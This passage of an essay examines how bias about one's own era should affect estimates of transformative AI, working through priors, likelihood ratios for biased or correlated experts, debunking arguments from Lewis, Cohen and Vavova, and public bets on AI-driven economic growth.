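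MacAskill has since become much less sceptical that the present is exceptional. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that people who reasoned from specific causes had predicted the coronavirus pandemic, solar power and AI better than people who assumed that broad trends would continue. He admitted that he had tracked these predictions only informally, so he may have remembered the successes best. He also singled out the next five to ten years because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. Treating our place in history as random leaves out this kind of evidence about a particular decade.

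### Using the same doubt twice

DeBoer presents human psychology as a reason to be "even more skeptical" about claims that already seem improbable. But how biased people are about their own era is a separate question from how rare exceptional eras are. A perfectly unbiased observer would still need a prior, and people could be badly biased even if half of all eras were exceptional.

MacAskill's 2019 figures show how the bias enters the calculation. He supposed that people at the hinge of history would certainly see signs of it, and that people in 1% of other centuries would see equally convincing signs, which gives a likelihood ratio of 100. He called 1% conservative, and listed the births of several religions, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars as times that might have seemed decisive. If 8% of ordinary centuries looked that way, the ratio would fall to 12.5. The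 table shows the result for two of the priors in the dispute.

| Prior | After a likelihood ratio of 100 | After a likelihood ratio of 12.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (MacAskill, 2019) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 5% (Ord) | 84% | 40% |

The fall from 84% to 40% already accounts for the tendency to see turning points everywhere. Also halving Ord's prior to 2.5%, because people overrate their own times, would lower the estimate to 24% but count the same bias twice. Even if people saw signs of a turning point in every century, the estimate would fall only to Ord's original 5%.

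A critic can also count the same doubt twice, by inferring from the long odds that believers in a special era must be biased, and then citing that bias as a further reason for doubt. DeBoer comes close to this when he suggests that people who expect great changes may need to feel important, a motive for which there is little direct evidence. Unless someone has measured the bias separately, it gives no reason for doubt beyond the long odds.

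Examples of bias can assume what they are meant to prove. MacAskill illustrates the tendency to see one's own time as special with Li Si, an official who urged the king of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin unified China in 221 BC, and later dynasties kept returning to the model of a single empire for some two thousand years, so although Li Si exaggerated, he was right that the moment was important.

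People who believe the present is exceptional can count their evidence twice too. Fast growth in recent decades already raises Alexander's 15%, so anyone who starts from that figure and then cites the same growth as evidence has used it twice. MacAskill prefers to start with an even spread of probability and treat today's fast growth as evidence, while Ord would build the advantage of early centuries into the prior. Either approach can work as long as each fact enters the calculation only once.

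Bias is a reason to adjust a prior when the prior rests on biased judgments. If historians list too many recent revolutions, as Wallace may have done in 1898, anyone who estimates the rate of revolutions from their list should correct for the excess. The same person can also discount what people today say about AI, because historians' mistakes about the past are separate from mistakes about the present.

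## How far should these biases lower confidence in claims about transformative AI?

A speaker's bias is a reason to rely less on what they say, but not to believe the opposite. The known biases should therefore lower confidence in a claim about AI only as far as that confidence came from people's judgement. They hardly affect claims about what models can do today, which outsiders can check, but matter much more for claims about how those abilities will affect the world.

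### What a biased speaker's word is worth

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is about to transform the world, and an AI researcher then tells them it is. How much this should raise their estimate depends on how often she would say so if it were false. The table uses an assumed 80% chance that she would say so if it were true.

| Chance that she says it if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability after hearing her |
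|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 47% |
| 40% | 2 | 18% |
| 80% | 1 | 10% |

The starting odds are 1:9. A likelihood ratio of 8 raises them to 8:9, a probability of 47%, and a ratio of 2 raises them to 2:9, or 18%. In the last row, she would make the claim equally often whether or not it was true, so hearing it leaves the odds at 1:9.

A reader who trusted someone's claim about transformative AI, and so raised their estimate that it was true from 10% to 47%, should return to 10% on learning that the person would have made the claim whether or not it was true. The estimate should fall below 10% only if people make the claim more often when it is false than when it is true. This could happen if, say, companies boasted most when their research was going badly, but a habit of overrating one's own time would not have that effect.

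A biased speaker can be more informative when she goes against her bias. In the middle row, the researcher's claim only doubles the odds, but if she declined to make it, the odds would fall to a third of their starting value (20% divided by 60%), and the estimate would drop from 10% to about 4%.

These percentages are invented, because nobody has measured how often AI researchers would predict a transformation in a world where none was coming. The founders of the field predicted one and expected it decades too early. But a review of old AI forecasts, cited by Karnofsky, found that after about 1973 few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. If researchers had predicted a transformation in every period, their predicting it now would not be evidence that one is coming. Since they largely stopped for a time, the ratio is probably above 1, but one retreat and one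 revival are too little evidence to estimate how far above.

### A thousand witnesses with one bias

When witnesses make their mistakes independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, so three people with a ratio of 2 are worth as much as one with a ratio of 8. Witnesses who share a bias are worth much less. Suppose that every AI researcher would recognise a coming transformation. If none is coming, there is still a 25% chance that a wave of enthusiasm leads the whole field to announce one. Otherwise, each researcher has a 10% chance of making the mistake alone. If n researchers all say that a transformation is coming, then:

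likelihood ratio = 1 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1ⁿ)

The first researcher raises the probability from 10% to about 25%, and the second raises it to 30%. The next thousand together add only one percentage point, because the combined likelihood ratio can never exceed 4. If their errors were independent, ten researchers would be enough to raise the probability above 99.9%.

A survey of thousands of AI researchers measures the field's opinion precisely, but it can't show whether the whole field is wrong in the same direction. Agreement between people with different biases is stronger evidence. Superforecasters, who are generalists, expect artificial general intelligence at about the same time as the experts, so working on AI is probably not the main reason that experts expect it. But both groups live in the same decade and read much of the same news, so their agreement can't rule out a bias that everyone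 has about their own time.

The choice of experts can mislead even if each expert is fair. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, gives the example of a juror who knows that a lawyer will find experts who support her side. The juror can discount their testimony without thinking any of them biased. Journalists looking for a striking prediction about AI may choose experts in much the same way.

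### Checking the sum

In a 1941 essay, part of which Futility Closet (2023) reprints, C. S. Lewis imagined a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, others have to work through the sum themselves, because examining the man's psychology can't tell them. If the sum is wrong, they can then ask whether his wishes led him astray.

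The motives of AI companies also don't matter when outsiders can check a claim themselves. Anthropic had good reason to want its model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but this could not affect the outside checks of the proof.

Lewis's advice is harder to follow when part of the calculation can't be checked. If a fire had destroyed the bank's records, the man's word might be the only evidence, and it would be sensible to ask whether he was prone to wishful thinking. Forecasts about AI usually fall between these cases, because they start from measurements and then rely on someone's judgement.

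Bias can begin with the choice of what to measure. An enthusiast can cite the length of the software tasks that models complete half the time, while a sceptic can cite their poor results on work that has no checkable answer. Both figures may be accurate. Tests of a model also don't show whether products built on it are useful, as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, his 2025 essay with Sayash Kapoor.

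Extending a trend leaves more room for hopes and fears to affect the conclusion. If the length of the software tasks that models complete half the time kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to about 2,700 in two years, which is more than a year of full-time work. If each doubling took twice as long, it would reach only 270 hours, or about seven weeks of full-time work. The existing measurements can't show which will happen, so people may well choose the outcome they already expected.

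The largest gap is between what a machine can do and what it will change. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and that its radiology staff has grown 55% since Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Hinton knew the technology as well as anyone, but that gave him no special knowledge of how hospitals work.

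### When does a belief's cause count against it?

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unsupported because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. C.S. Lewis called a bad version of this "Bulverism", after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone, because he can assume his opponent is wrong and explain how the mistake came about. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes another passage, in which Lewis says that Bulverists attribute their opponents' beliefs to "causes and not reasons" and their own to reasons and not causes.

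But some causes of belief do seem troubling. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements true because of what their words mean and statements true because of how the world is. Harvard graduates tended to reject it, although they knew the same arguments. So Cohen had reason to think he would have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard.

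White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with a harmless cause of belief. He believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen, and this memory both causes and justifies the belief. According to Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, White argues that a case like Cohen's is worrying only because it shows that other intelligent people disagree. White also doubts that people must find independent grounds for trusting their own reasoning, because nobody could do so for all their beliefs at once.

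Vavova also rejects that demand, but she doesn't think disagreement is the source of the problem. If everyone had the same bias, nobody would disagree, but they would still have reason to worry. This matters for chronocentrism because everyone now alive belongs to the same period, and nobody from another century can object.

Her own rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. She imagines an experiment in which participants read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients and find it convincing. The experimenters then reveal that they had shown half the participants hidden images that made them read the data that way. Each participant now has a 50% chance of being in that half and should become less confident. Rereading the data doesn't help, because people in the manipulated half would still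 find it convincing. The experimenters have no such reason to doubt themselves, because they know only that anyone might conceivably be under some hidden influence.

The research on how people judge their own era gives AI forecasters a weaker reason of this kind, because the errors it finds don't all run in one direction. Students in the 12-country survey who ranked George W. Bush among the most influential people of a thousand years were probably overrating the present. The Swiss students who underestimated a doubling epidemic failed to see how fast it was growing. Vavova notes that people generally can't correct for an influence without knowing how it has affected them, and that the right correction may be upward, downward or none at all.

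Someone who learns only that intuitions about the present are unreliable should rely on them less, whether they support or oppose a claim. Suppose the rest of the evidence supports a 10% probability for some claim about transformative AI. An enthusiast whose intuition led her to 90% should lower her estimate towards 10%, and a sceptic whose intuition led him to 1% should raise his.

In other cases, learning that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief is worrying but doesn't justify giving the belief up. Yarandi calls these "gray cases" in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, and argues that what the person has learned can still give them a reason to act. An engineer who, like all her colleagues, expects AI to transform the world may be in this position. She doesn't have to drop the belief, but she has good reason to read its best critics.

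### Sceptics have motives too

DeBoer charges that AI enthusiasts need to feel important, and people on the other side face a similar charge. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and admits to sharing that wish. Either remark could be true of the people it describes without being evidence about AI. The blog post then criticises the essay's arguments, as Lewis thought critics should.

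The calculation for the AI researcher also applies to denials. If a critic would be equally likely to call AI overhyped whether or not the world was about to change, hearing the critic say so should leave the estimate at 10%.

According to Ballantyne, we can discount someone's word on grounds of bias only if we have reason to think that some factor tends to distort judgements of that kind and that it applies to this person, and we know of nothing that counteracts it. For example, we might discount a father's praise for his son's playing at a music contest, but his opinion may be worth hearing if he is a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism.

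Owning shares in an AI company plausibly distorts judgement in the same way as being a contestant's father, and a good record of scored forecasts might be the equivalent of the training. The supposed need to feel important is a weaker reason to discount anyone's claims about AI, because there is little evidence that it affects them. Campbell and Kay's experiment provides slightly better evidence that wanting AI to be ordinary affects judgement, though the experiment concerned a climate forecast.

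People are also poor judges of their own bias. They judge others by their behaviour but themselves by introspection, which does not reveal most biases. Ballantyne describes research in which people still saw more bias in others than in themselves after reading or hearing detailed reports of the others' thoughts. Trying hard to be fair can make this worse, because people take their effort as a sign that they succeeded.

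He compares their situation to that of a pilot flying a small aircraft above 10,000 feet. Lack of oxygen can ruin her reasoning while leaving her feeling clear-headed, so she needs an oxygen detector to tell whether she is impaired, because she can't find out by rechecking her fuel calculations. The nearest equivalent for people who make claims about AI is a list of precise predictions that someone else has scored. Neither side has done well by that test. The early enthusiasts' predictions were decades too early, and the superforecasters of 2022 were too cautious.

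### How large a discount do people defend?

DeBoer argues for the largest reduction in confidence. He recommends "extreme skepticism" towards any claim that the present is particularly important, especially the claim that AI will overturn civilisation. He thinks people looking back in 25, 50 or 500 years will almost certainly not see the 2020s, or even the first half of this century, as a key turning point.

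The bet deBoer offered Alexander in 2026 is much less sweeping. According to *zeshen's shortform*, he wins only if all its terms hold on 14 February 2029. The terms include unemployment of no more than 18%, output no more than 30% below or 35% above its February 2026 level, and productivity growth of no more than 8% in any one year and no more than 20% over the three years.

Productivity could therefore grow by 6% a year, about three times its recent rate, and deBoer could still win the bet. Few economists would call that an ordinary period. He could also lose for a trivial reason, because he loses if any official occupational category loses half its jobs. zeshen would take deBoer's side on every condition except that one, since some categories are very small.

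Karnofsky treats doubt about transformative AI as a burden of proof that evidence can meet. He compares it to hearing a founder say her start-up will be the next Google. A listener may find no flaw in her plan, but knows that hardly any start-ups become Google, so asks what makes this one different. For a starting point on AI, Karnofsky used a report from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he then helped to run. The report's estimate is based only on how long people had tried to build artificial general intelligence, how much effort they had put in, and their lack of success so far. The last column below shows how strong the remaining evidence would have to be to move from the report's best guess to Karnofsky's own 2021 estimate.

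| By the end of | Best guess from effort alone | Karnofsky's estimate | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | more than 10% | at least 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | about 50% | about 7 |
| 2100 | 20% | about two-thirds | about 8 |

On these figures the burden of evidence is modest, since one unbiased researcher in the first example supplied a ratio of 8. But the report's starting probability for 2100 ranged from 5% to 35%, so the ratio needed could be anywhere from about 4 to 38. Karnofsky was also especially sceptical of dates before 2036, because the world economy had grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries and showed no sign of speeding up.

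His treatment of bias is less satisfactory. He grants that many people throughout history have called their own cause hugely important, and that most of them must have been wrong. He says the question is whether his claim has better arguments or more trustworthy people behind it than theirs did, and that anyone who has read this far into his series is well placed to judge. Those readers know the arguments, but most people who found them unconvincing had probably stopped reading by then.

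Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes a case for caution that doesn't depend on psychology. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They argue that a technology changes the world in stages. Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Building a better language model is invention, using it to make a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor think most progress in generative AI so far has been invention, and they expect diffusion to stay slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

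This argument would work even if every AI researcher were unbiased. It counts against the claim that a transformation is about to happen more than against the claim that it will be as large as the industrial revolution, which took generations to spread.

AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that people are often less cautious than this. Its example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The company briefly took it down, and afterwards millions of people went on asking it for facts. This is a good counterexample to the idea that errors always slow adoption, but it is weaker evidence about hospitals or power stations, where a mistake can kill someone and the law may require tests.

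Some people have become more sceptical for poor reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote on their website, AI as Normal Technology, that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025. They complained that people who changed their minds because of one product may not have understood the argument, and asked how reliable those people's evidence had been to begin with. The same question applies to anyone whose expectations of AI jump with each impressive release.

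Other sceptics accept that AI will become very capable but doubt that the world will change much. Sempere (2023), in *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, thinks AI might reach a level that would have looked like magic to earlier generations and still not exceed people's ability to adapt. He compares this to the industrial revolution, which he calls "transformative but not that transformative". AI that caused a change of that size would still meet the definition of transformative AI, so part of this dispute is about what "transformative" means.

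Bets make such differences clearer. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan expects AI, like electricity or the internet, to take decades to have its full effect. Karnofsky suspects it will change the world economy dramatically, for better or worse. Their bet runs until the end of 2044.

Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a larger bet that followed in August 2026. William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American output per person, after inflation, will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Only growth above the previous peak counts, so a recovery from a recession can't win the bet. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against them. At those odds, the bet favours MacAskill's side if the chance of such growth is above 20% and Moll's side if it is below. Someone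 who put the chance at 25% and someone who put it at 15% could both have been glad to take part, so the two sides need not be far apart.

MacAskill's willingness to bet fits the change in his views since 2019. But growth of 15% in one year would be far faster than any growth during the industrial revolution, so even if he loses, AI could still be transformative at a slower pace.

### From measured capability to "the most important century"

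People who argue about whether AI is "hype" often lump together claims that depend on human judgement to very different degrees.

| Claim | What it rests on | Exposure to bias |
|---|---|---|
| AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis | A proof that outsiders checked | Very low |
| Models complete 27-hour software tasks half the time | Measurements on tasks that evaluators chose | Low |
| The length of those tasks will keep doubling until 2028 | A judgement about which trend to extend | Moderate |
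| AI will transform the economy within 20 years | Judgements about how people and firms will use it | High |
| This is the most important century | A comparison with every century still to come | Very high |

A discount that is right for one row can be wrong for another. It is Bulver's mistake to doubt the Riemann proof because Anthropic has shares to sell. But the proof's soundness is not enough reason to accept a 20-year forecast, which also depends on judgements about people and firms.

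The errors also compound from one claim to the next. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two-thirds. If it came, he saw at least a 50% chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened too, he saw at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying the three figures gives about 17%. If a reader who suspects some bias lowers them to a half, a third and a third, the chance of transformative AI falls by a quarter, from 67% to 50%, but the chance of the whole sequence falls by two-thirds, to less than 6%.

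The claim about the century also has a much lower prior. Karnofsky put it at about one in 1,000 for any given century, even after allowing for how early in history the present may be. Raising that to the 15–30% he defended takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430, compared with about 8 for transformative AI by 2100. Much of that extra evidence would have to concern what happens after such AI arrives, which nobody can measure yet.
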